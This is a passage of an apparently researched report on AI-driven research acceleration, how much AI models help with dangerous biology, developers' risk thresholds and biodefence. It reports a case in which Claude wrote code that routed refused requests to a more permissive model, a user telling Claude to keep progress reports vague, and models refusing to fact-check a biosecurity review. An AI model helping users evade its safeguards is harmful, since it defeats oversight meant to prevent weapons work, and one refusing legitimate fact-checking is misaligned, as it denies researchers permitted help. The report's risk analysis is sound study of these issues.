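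METR guesses that AI's own contribution to research explains about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in computing power is not the explanation. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

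The figures fit what happened in cybersecurity well. If progress runs at *r* times its old pace, then after *t* months the newest model is (*r* − 1) × *t* months ahead of the old trend. For the six months from October 2025 to April 2026, an *r* of 1.9 gives a lead of 5.4 months, and METR's interval for *r* gives a lead of 3 to 11 months. The Cyber-ECI puts Mythos Preview seven months ahead, with an interval of 3 to 13. Hacking ability may therefore have kept pace with the other abilities of Anthropic's models rather than jumped by itself. The comparison is partly circular, because Mythos Preview is presumably one of the models that make Anthropic's recent progress look fast, and the two indices measure their trends from different dates. Even so, it shows that the April result can be explained without a cause specific to cybersecurity.

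Faster progress makes surprises more likely for anyone who plans on a fixed schedule. If companies release models as often as before but improve them twice as fast, each release brings twice the gain. Tests also go out of date sooner. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and at double the old rate, models would improve as much in that time as they used to in ten months.

Fast progress need not surprise forecasters who know the rate, since they can extrapolate it as easily as slow progress, but nobody knows the current rate. At 1.3 times the old pace, the next six months would bring about eight months' worth of the old progress, and at 3 times they would bring eighteen. On a task with a long chain of steps, that could be the difference between a model that hardly ever finishes and one that usually does.

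The pace may not stay constant either. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) extrapolates the acceleration, assuming that better models speed up the research that produces still better models. This extrapolation, which Cotra calls naive, leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. But METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, treats such a runaway process as a serious possibility for 2027.

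Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this study, also concluded that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Days later, Anthropic declared in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed in current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July, but agrees that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

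The strongest reason to doubt a runaway process is that research involves more than well-specified tasks. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such weak judgement might slow AI research considerably, but it is less reassuring about hacking, where a program can check most of the work. Progress of that kind is also becoming harder to track with METR's own tests, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Anthropic can watch its unreleased models improve from week to week, but people outside the company mostly see several months of progress at once, when a model is released.

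## How much can AI models already help with dangerous biology?

AISI tests whether a model can take over a network by building one and letting the model attack it. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test in biology, because a successful attempt would produce a weapon. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence, which becomes harder to collect the closer it gets to real harm. A written test of a model's knowledge takes hours. In a planning task, a model or a person using one writes a plan for a piece of work, and experts mark it. A trial with people in a real laboratory takes months. Records of attempted misuse are the most direct evidence, but developers hold most of them and choose what to publish.

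So far, AI models have done better on written tests than at helping beginners with laboratory work. By mid-2025, the best models outscored most virologists on questions about laboratory problems. Yet beginners with such models were no more likely to finish the core laboratory work than beginners with only the internet.

### Written tests

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed with 57 expert virologists. Its 322 multiple-choice questions, many with images, cover the practical problems virologists face when an experiment goes wrong, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, outperformed 94% of the virologists on questions from their own specialties.

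The virologists averaged about 22% and o3 about 44%. Both scores look low because a test-taker gets credit for a question only by picking out every true statement from a list of four to ten (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). With six statements, someone who judges each one correctly 78% of the time gets about 23% of the questions right (0.78 to the sixth power), and someone who manages 87% gets about 43%. So o3 may have been only moderately more reliable than the virologists on any single statement. The virologists also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask a colleague.

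Newer models score higher on many such tests, though not on all. OpenAI reported in 2026 that GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% on a test of correcting laboratory procedures, below the experts' 54%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model led on most of the life-science benchmarks that the company and its partners ran, including ones on designing proteins and analyzing biological data. Those benchmarks cover skills that ordinary researchers need, so a high score does not show that a model could help make a weapon.

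Epoch AI examined how eight AI companies test for biological risk and found that models had quickly saturated all the public benchmarks, even those designed to measure practical laboratory skill. It is hard to tell from this how dangerous the models are, because the tests leave out much of what makes laboratory work difficult.

### Plans and problems on paper

A model that answers questions well may still be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask. To measure uplift, Zhang and colleagues gave beginners eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours, and let only some of the beginners use AI. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts working without AI also had scores on four of the problem sets, and the beginners with AI beat them on three.

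The models often did better alone than when beginners used them, so the beginners were evidently ignoring good advice or asking for it badly. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models dated from early and mid-2025, and developers have since added stronger filters.

The study's result is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. The comparison with experts rests on written and multiple-choice tests taken by only ten people, who alternated between working with and without AI. Some participants had tested language models before. A few found questions from two of the public benchmarks online, although the researchers asked them not to look at the answers. The study still shows that AI can greatly improve a beginner's answers, but the size of the improvement could be quite different in another group.

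Trained biologists also write better plans with AI. In OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4, 50 experts gained 0.88 points for accuracy on a ten-point scale and 50 students gained 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic ran two trials before it announced Mythos Preview, one on virology procedures and one on catastrophic scenarios. In the virology trial, plans contained an average of 11.6 critical failures when people had only the internet, 6.5 when they had Opus 4.6, and 4.3 when they had Mythos Preview.

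That is a large reduction, but a plan with four critical failures will not work unless someone corrects them. None of the plans in Anthropic's trials was fully workable. Expert reviewers found that Mythos Preview tended to overcomplicate experiments and was poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones. A beginner would probably miss such mistakes, though someone with years of laboratory experience might catch them.

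### A trial in a real laboratory

The best evidence on hands-on work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off.

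For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants came to a fully equipped laboratory for four hours each weekday. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no instruction in biology. The five tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless stand-in. Each participant received only a goal and had to work out the method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

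The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the stand-in virus. Hardly anyone did, and the results were far below what the researchers had assumed when they planned the trial. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey in which outsiders also predicted better results. The respondents were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

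| Share completing the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast in the survey | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

With so few successes, the trial cannot rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. Its 95% interval for how likely a beginner is to finish with AI ranges from about a quarter to 2.6 times the likelihood without it. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size with such low completion rates would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. The trial therefore found no significant difference on the full sequence, but this does not show that AI provided no uplift.

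The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 79.7% and 62.5%. About equal numbers dropped out of each group, so selective dropout probably does not explain this result, but with several comparisons, one could look significant by chance. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

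Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also combined all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing that completions were rare. With it, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The most natural reading is that AI helped a little on average, but it may not have helped at all.

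The records of what participants did suggest why the models helped so little. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often got genetic sequences and materials wrong in the DNA task, and beginners could not spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because it is easier to copy a hand movement than to follow a description of one. Two-fifths of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Heavy users of the models did no better at growing cells than light users. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

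The work was in some ways easier in the trial than it would be for someone acting alone, because participants had a laboratory and supplies, were given a simplified DNA task, and did not have to join the separate tasks into one project. The participants may also not be the people to worry about most, since a trained biologist could correct errors that stopped a student.

The trial also provides little evidence about the models of late 2026. It tested the generation of o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only partway through. A newer model might give the correct sequence where the tested models gave a wrong one, and a person who has used AI daily for another year might ask better questions. Hong and colleagues write that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case, and the upper limit of 2.6 applies only to the models they tested.

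There is little newer laboratory evidence. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless substance, with or without an AI model. The pilot had at most ten participants, so it could detect only a very large effect. There appears to be no published laboratory trial with experienced biologists, or with any of the Mythos or Astra models.

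### Viruses designed by specialised models

Reports of "AI-designed viruses" concern specialised biological models. Unlike chatbots, which learn mainly from text and answer in text, these models learn from large collections of genetic or protein sequences and produce other sequences. Their output does not include instructions for making anything, and someone without training would not know which sequences were worth testing.

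In September 2025 researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, reported that they had used such models to design complete virus genomes. They built a few hundred of the designs, and sixteen produced working viruses. These viruses infect only bacteria, and the researchers had excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the original models' training data. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) write in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that a Stanford team reported a designed virus in August 2026, and call it the first use of the technology to create an organism not seen in nature. The two reports probably belong to the same line of research.

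The result shows that a model can produce a whole working genome, which is far more impressive than answering questions about one. But most of the designs failed, and expert scientists chose the target, filtered the designs and did the laboratory work, so the uplift went to people who were already very capable. Researchers from six universities, including Johns Hopkins and Oxford, have warned that developers often release these specialised models without even basic safety assessments.

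General-purpose models could eventually make the specialised ones easier to use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents may increasingly be able to build approximate versions of restricted biological tools from public material, or help users restore abilities that developers had removed. This would matter most for tools that developers keep safe by restricting access. The Forum is an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and it helped to fund the Hong trial.

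### What Anthropic found among its users

In its September threat report, Anthropic described five cases in which people used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. To its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries. The people were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm.

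Two cases concerned experiments that would give dangerous viruses new or stronger properties. In May 2026, a filter blocked a request for help with a funding application for such work. The work was to take place at a military research institute, but the application presented the researchers as civilians. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator was back within days. The operator then had the platform identify requests that Claude would refuse and send them to another company's more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the operator had described as a fix for excessive refusals.

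In the other virus case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on an animal virus. Anthropic's filters confined the work to its weakest models, so the researcher mostly got clerical help and basic help with study design. Anthropic thinks the group probably had physical samples of the virus, which suggests the planning was more than theoretical.

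The filters did not stop the remaining three projects. In about an hour, a customer of another covert reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete funding application for research on how certain viruses evade the immune system. The stated aim was to weaken the virus. Two researchers in state-supported programmes worked on toxins, research that could lead to either medicines or weapons. One told Claude to keep the descriptions in official progress reports vague. Anthropic had designed its filters to keep beginners from making known weapons, not to judge whether an expert's work on new substances was legitimate.

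These cases show that scientists at institutions Anthropic worries about want its models enough to evade its controls. They are poor evidence of how much the models helped, since drafting an application in an hour saves time, but the experiment might still have gone ahead without that help. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company presents the cases as evidence of risky research and determined evasion, "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

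### The developers' thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI each use two levels of biological and chemical capability. The lower level concerns help for people with little training, and the higher level concerns new weapons.

| Level | What a model at this level could do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's CB-1 | Meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon |
| Anthropic's CB-2 | Stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons |
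| OpenAI's High | Meaningfully help a person with basic relevant training create a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI's Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without people |

Anthropic treats its recent top models as having reached CB-1. In June it put Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. CB-2 requires a model to replace an expert, so a model can fall short of it and still be quite dangerous when experts use it.

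Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company revised CB-2, its novel-weapons threshold, over the summer, so judgements made before and after the revision are not strictly comparable. Anthropic judged in September, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold, and in November that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the November decision but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would give advance warning of a sudden gain.

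OpenAI has applied its High level for biology since July 2025, when it released an agent version of ChatGPT. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a beginner cause severe harm. OpenAI announced a Critical rating for cybersecurity but none for biology in the safety overview of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

The thresholds are less precise than they sound, because nobody has a standard way to measure "meaningful" help or, without a rare expert's work for comparison, to test whether a model can replace that expert. OpenAI could point to working exploits when it rated Astra in cybersecurity, but in biology both companies have to infer practical ability largely from written work. They are also judging their own products.

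### Benchmarks and real-world risk

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) is mainly about the gap between written work and actual danger. Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia with about fifteen years in and around biodefence, reviewed hundreds of papers on the subject. He argues that the tests fall far short of estimating real-world risk.

Benchmarks provide some evidence about how much AI improves a person's chance of making a biological weapon, although the Hong trial shows how unreliable that evidence can be. They provide no evidence about how many people would try, what materials they could get or whether the police would stop them. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 people a year seriously try and each has a one in 10,000 chance of success. The chance that someone succeeds in a given year is then about 0.2%. If AI doubles each person's chance,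 the total rises to about 0.4%. If AI also makes the project look feasible enough that ten times as many people try, the total rises to about 4%. Benchmarks may therefore exaggerate the danger, but they could also understate it.

Expert opinion only partly fills this gap. Bettelheim and Owens report that the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed over 100 national security specialists, and 70% thought that AI either already makes it meaningfully more likely that someone will develop a biological weapon or will within two to three years. They thought the main threat was that AI would help less skilled people and states. A different group of experts, who made forecasts for the Hong trial, overestimated both success rates, which is a reason not to rely heavily on such surveys.

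Developers do not dispute that their evidence is uncertain, but they argue that waiting for certainty would be worse. Anthropic says that tests clearly showed its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, and that it can no longer give this assurance for its current models. It therefore put stronger restrictions on biology questions in Fable 5 before it had proof of harm. The timing of the Hong trial supports this approach. The laboratory work ended in August 2025, and by the time the results came out in February 2026, newer models had replaced most of those tested. A company that waited for a trial of each model would nearly always be acting on results for the previous model. The only conclusive proof of danger would be an attack, which might kill a great many people.

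This reasoning justifies restrictions under uncertainty, but it does not establish how strict they should be or what evidence would be enough to relax them. If an ambiguous test result always counts in favour of caution, the restrictions can only tighten, hindering legitimate researchers. Turner met a minor form of this problem when he asked AI agents to check the facts in his review. Nearly every model he tried refused because of the subject, so he checked it by hand.

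## Could biology see a jump like the one in cyber?

Mythos Preview's effect on cybersecurity came as a surprise in April 2026. In June, after describing that effect, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, "I believe that biological risks may soon follow". By September, an AI safety expert had warned in the Financial Times of "a 'Mythos' moment for AI and Bio", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*.

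A comparable jump in biology would have to show up in dangerous laboratory work, not only in test scores. There is no public evidence of this yet.

### Why it might happen

The same general-purpose models do both cyber and biology work. Amodei's warning relies on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as developers use more computing power. Amodei writes that these laws have held for over a decade, and they predict gains in general ability, not in one chosen skill. Skill at planning experiments, or at working out why one failed, could therefore emerge without anyone intending it, as Anthropic believes Mythos Preview's hacking skill did. The developer might discover it only when testing a finished model.

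SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* supports this with data from its Bio Capabilities Index, which combines several benchmarks covering skills from laboratory troubleshooting to writing code that runs laboratory machines. Scores have clearly risen from one generation of models to the next. SecureBio also compares models' cyber and biology abilities, and takes the relationship as a sign that biology will follow the same course as cyber. But these models have improved at nearly everything over the same period, including harmless skills, so the joint rise in cyber and biology is weak evidence of what happens in a laboratory. The argument is still weakest on a question a reader asked under the post, which is how anyone would prove that a higher index score makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory.

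A jump could also start with the specialised models that design proteins and genomes, and one has already happened in a narrow task. Drug developers often need proteins that bind to a chosen target. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, reports that about one in a thousand designs for such proteins worked in 2022, and that about half worked by 2025, with AI. A team now has to make and test about two designs for each success instead of a thousand, so a small group can do work that it couldn't do before. Kaelber, who uses AI in bioengineering and studies how viruses move between species, expects the people and money needed for virus engineering to keep falling as well.

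So far these design tools have needed expert users. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) suggests that AI agents could someday operate them, which would reduce the expertise required. A general agent and a design tool could then be dangerous together, even if each seemed safe when tested separately.

### Why it might not

Sceptics reply that knowing what to do is only part of the problem. After the announcement of the Stanford viruses, Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) noted that AI-enabled biology still involves "a huge amount of manual lab work". Panjabi (2026) argues in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* that even if a model can write a protocol for making a pathogen, a person still needs synthesised DNA, equipment and a laboratory to make it, and that AI has not yet removed those barriers.

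Much laboratory work also depends on tacit skill, which people learn by doing and can't fully put into words. An experienced biologist may recognize an unhealthy culture at a glance but be unable to explain how. This may be why beginners in the trial by Hong and colleagues found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

Time is another obstacle. Amodei's essay predicts that AI simulation may soon replace many slow, expensive steps in testing drugs. Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a polemical reply written under a pseudonym, treats this prediction as proof that people in AI biosecurity do not understand biology. According to Summarised Essays' summary of the reply, *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio* (2026), cells grow at their own pace and experiments take weeks or months, so faster thinking does not remove the bottleneck. Even if Amodei is right about drugs,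 this might not help a weapon maker much. His examples include predicting toxicity and choosing doses, for which drug companies have large collections of past results. A simulation would have no comparable record of new biological weapons to learn from.

Some people who design viruses doubt that even the design work will become easy. Belshaw, in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*, quotes one of them, Claus Wilke, who also develops AI systems for protein design. Kaelber thinks such scientists are too dismissive, but also rejects the prediction that AI will invent a virus that could end civilisation. Kaelber says AI tools already beat experts at certain design tasks and can help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses, but cannot invent a virus from nothing or make one without supplies that are hard to get. Guerra agrees that no model can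 yet design a virus that infects humans.

Very few people seem to want to carry out such an attack. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine a year, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* This is good evidence that skill alone rarely leads to an attack, but it covers a fairly small group of people who spent years in training. If one in a million people with the ability to attack would do so, there would probably be no attackers among the roughly 250,000 Americans who have earned such a PhD since 2001, but about fifty among 50 million people. No model is close to giving 50 million people that ability, so for now it is reassuring that so few people seem to want to attack.

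### How far the comparison with hacking goes

A computer can check within seconds whether an exploit worked, which makes hacking well suited to reinforcement learning. In biology, a computer can check only some of the work this quickly, such as analysing data or predicting a protein's shape. Finding out whether a living thing behaves as planned requires an experiment. If one round of experiments takes two weeks, a developer gets 26 rounds a year. A robotic laboratory can test thousands of samples in each round, but any correction that depends on the results has to wait until the round ends. Fast progress is therefore most likely in the parts of biology that a computer can check.

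A second difference is that a model can carry out every step of a cyberattack itself. In biology, people do many of the steps by hand. If the model is responsible for *m* steps, each with a chance *p* of success, and a person does *h* steps by hand, each with a chance *q*, then the whole project succeeds with probability

*p*^*m* × *q*^*h*

if the steps are independent and nobody retries. Even a perfect model cannot raise this above *q*^*h*. The table applies the formula to an imaginary project of ten steps.

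| Who does the steps | Model succeeds at 80% of its steps | Model succeeds at 98% of its steps |
|---|---|---|
| Model does all ten | 11% | 82% |
| Model does five, a beginner does five (60% each) | 3% | 7% |
| Model does five, an experienced worker does five (95% each) | 25% | 70% |

The same improvement in the model raises the experienced worker's chances a great deal but the beginner's only a little. The figures are invented, but they suggest a jump in biology would appear first among trained people. A trial with beginners, like the one by Hong and colleagues, could easily miss it.

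The model could also improve the steps done by hand. A former official told Axios that AI gives people with limited experience a better chance of succeeding in experiments. If advice raised the beginner's success rate on each step from 60% to 85%, the project's overall chance of success with the better model would rise from 7% to 40%. A model that can watch someone work and correct their technique might therefore matter more than one that writes better plans.

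Failed attempts matter much less in software than in biology. When Anthropic searched OpenBSD with Mythos Preview, it hardly mattered that most runs found nothing important. A failed biology experiment uses up materials and weeks of work, and with a dangerous organism it could infect the person doing it. Each new order of materials also gives a supplier another chance to notice something odd. It is also often unclear why an experiment failed, which makes a retry less useful. Models could help find the reason, since troubleshooting is one of the things they do best on written tests.

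The nearest equivalent in biology to a hacking model's harness is a cloud laboratory, an automated facility that customers control over the internet. Panjabi names cloud laboratories, DNA suppliers and benchtop synthesisers (small machines that make DNA) as the places where a digital capability becomes a physical one. If such services became cheap and did little to check their customers, dangerous work would get easier even without better AI. Strict checks would still be useful against someone with an excellent model.

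Better models could therefore remove mistakes from plans, raise the share of designs that work and explain failures, and they may be able to teach some hand skills through pictures and video. They cannot make cells grow faster, supply controlled materials or fully replace experiments in showing whether a new organism would spread as intended. A jump confined to planning and design is quite plausible. A jump that let an untrained person complete the whole process at home is much less plausible, unless laboratory automation also improves a great deal.

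### Why the warning could come late

Nobody can safely run a test like Zero Energy in biology. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this biases companies towards finding that a model has not crossed the highest thresholds. A company needs evidence about the whole process to conclude that a model has crossed a threshold, but can conclude that it has not by pointing to a single missing or uncertain part. Some part is always uncertain because nobody can ethically test the whole process, so a company can reach this conclusion in good faith.

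Companies do not always wait for a model to reach a threshold before they act. When Anthropic strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it called the step "precautionary and provisional" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). It took similar precautions with Fable 5. But companies take such steps at their own discretion and may choose not to take them.

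The indirect tests also have problems, because models have saturated the public benchmarks and safeguards can distort the remaining results. Some newer models score lower on SecureBio's index than older ones in the same family because they refuse the riskier questions. An outsider who tested only the public version might think a model's ability had fallen when it had risen. For a reliable result, the tester needs a version without safeguards, which only the developer can provide. SecureBio wants the US government to require independent biology tests for any model the government buys or uses. It also wants the government to offer some liability protection to developers that submit their models and act on the findings.

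Trials with people take months, so developers rely heavily on small panels of experts. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic that the model probably fell short of CB-2, the company's threshold for new weapons, but finds the evidence thin. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in some tests, and only three assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. Anthropic seemed to have added no automated test for this threshold since May. The reviewers estimated that human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, and the model might have scored higher with a larger budget. Anthropic also disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although Amodei had called in June for mandatory third-party testing that would cover biological weapons.

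Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons used to cover a model that could "significantly help" attackers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It now covers one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic accepts that its models may give relevant attackers significant help, but finds that they do not meet the new threshold. Companies have good reasons to define a threshold more precisely, but changing one as models approach it makes it less useful as a warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects AI companies to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it in a seemingly harmless way, and to act on an obviously risky model even if it technically falls short. Such decisions would often be sensible, but nobody outside the company could predict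 them.

The November tests of Mythos 5.2 show how a jump might escape notice. Teams of experts used the model to write reports on two practice scenarios, one about viruses that infect only bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report to date has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still made frequent, subtle errors of judgement, such as exaggerating how new an idea was. Mowshowitz asked what result would have shown that the model had crossed CB-2. Mowshowitz predicts a step change at some point, because someone will find a way around these failures, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

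That doubt seems justified. The time saved nearly doubled while feasibility stayed low, much as models completed more and more steps of The Last Ones before any of them finished it. If poor judgement is the only weak step, a modest improvement in it could change the overall result very quickly. The low scores may instead reflect several separate weaknesses, in which case progress would be slower. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without a published cut-off or a breakdown of the failures.

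Anthropic does not appear to have replied to this criticism, but its practice partly addresses it. In September it released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, even though it judged Fable 5.1 to be below the threshold. If Anthropic's tests miss a jump, those safeguards will still apply to the public. There would be less protection against misuse by vetted users of Mythos, who get more permissive safeguards in biology.

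The LessWrong post proposes adding warning levels below the final threshold and tying them to results that a company can collect, such as how long people take in an uplift trial or how often an expert has to correct the model. The company would commit to these levels before seeing the results. If it had set the limit at, say, 12 days, a rise from 8.4 to 15 days could then trigger stronger protections automatically. Choosing the numbers is difficult, and the post leaves that to experts. Even good levels for chatbots could miss a jump in someone else's specialised design tool.

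### Defending people instead of programs

A software company can often patch a serious flaw within days, but there is no equivalent update for the human body. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed exceptionally fast, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to approval, and billions of people then had to receive them. A dangerous virus also copies itself, so one successful attack could harm people far from the original target.

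Kaelber thinks that stronger safeguards on the leading models, or slower development, would limit biological threats less than cyber threats, because chatbots are not the most important tools for designing biological products. The main defence would have to be the ability to stop pandemics of known viruses, since a near-term attacker would probably start from one. Much of the work to build that ability would also help against natural outbreaks, so it would be worth doing even if Kaelber is wrong about AI.

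Guerra proposes several layers of defence. The outermost is mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. Suppliers would confirm that each customer is a legitimate researcher, keep records of orders and check the requested sequences against a list of dangerous ones. Similar rules would apply to sales of machines that make DNA. The heads of the leading AI companies endorsed this approach in June. Guerra also wants to limit access to data that could teach models to design dangerous viruses, but keep it available to scientists who need it for vaccines and treatments.

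Neither measure is enough by itself. Some people can grow biological material without buying it, and others have enough expertise to manage without AI. Screening against a list of known threats is least useful for new designs, and AI-designed molecules have already got past screening in tests. Guerra hopes that screening will eventually recognise dangerous sequences that are not on any list.

The remaining layers work after someone has released a pathogen. An early-warning system would look for unusual outbreaks. If infections double every five days, an outbreak found twenty days earlier is a sixteenth of the size. Investigators would then try to trace the pathogen to its maker, while governments and vaccine makers responded quickly enough to limit the harm. Guerra believes that these abilities would also deter attacks if governments demonstrated them publicly on natural outbreaks. That might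 discourage a state, which has a lot to lose, but it would probably have less effect on a small group that doesn't mind being caught. Guerra adds that the system has to be international and include China, because a defence that covers half the world will not contain a pandemic.

Panjabi is more concerned with when to act, and gives an example from 2023. H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi's team had already agreed that sustained spread between people would trigger a pandemic alert. Data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual rise in cases, so Panjabi advised waiting.

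Panjabi argues that AI has no such triggers. Bill Gates has warned that AI crossed a threshold for biological attacks this year, but nothing followed because nobody had decided beforehand what should happen. The voluntary accord that President Trump and AI company leaders signed in October still largely lets companies decide when a risk is serious enough to act on. Panjabi proposes three triggers, each with its own response.

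| Evidence to watch for | Response |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced training used AI to solve laboratory problems that used to require expert judgement | Independent testing of models before release |
| Someone ordered a worrying AI-generated sequence from a DNA supplier or ran it through an automated laboratory | Watermarks and tracing tools for biological design systems |
| AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening by DNA suppliers, cloud laboratories and makers of benchtop synthesisers |

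These triggers are better than vague alarm because they concern what people can do in a laboratory, not whether a chatbot answered a dangerous question. But they work less well than the bird flu trigger, which relied on data that hospitals were already collecting. A DNA supplier may be unable to tell that a sequence came from AI unless the design tool has marked it, so the tracing system has to exist before anyone can detect the event meant to prompt it. Similarly, independent testing would be one of the main ways to learn that models had started to replace expert judgement. Governments would do better to begin these responses now, before the triggers occur. A bipartisan US Senate bill on screening has not moved since January.

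"Substantially" also needs a numerical threshold. Without one, two officials could read the uncertain results of the trial by Hong and colleagues and disagree about whether they meet Panjabi's third trigger, a disagreement that a trigger is supposed to prevent.

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock et al., 2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, imagines that an attack has already happened and works backwards to its causes. It examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack, and describes two hypothetical scenarios. It also makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may happen.

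Specific predictions are useful in a field where forecasters can often claim afterwards to have been right, but these will be hard to score. Nobody can fully check a prediction about how the first attack happens until there has been one, and a single case would be weak evidence about the next. If the attack came through computers, it would also provide little evidence about biology. Until an attack happens, the study's practical value is in the mistakes it identifies, which developers and governments can correct now.

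## Do attackers or defenders gain more from better models?

Unlike the human body, software can be patched, but a patch protects a customer only after someone finds the flaw, the software's maker writes and tests a fix, and the customer installs it. The slowest of these three stages determines how much defenders gain.

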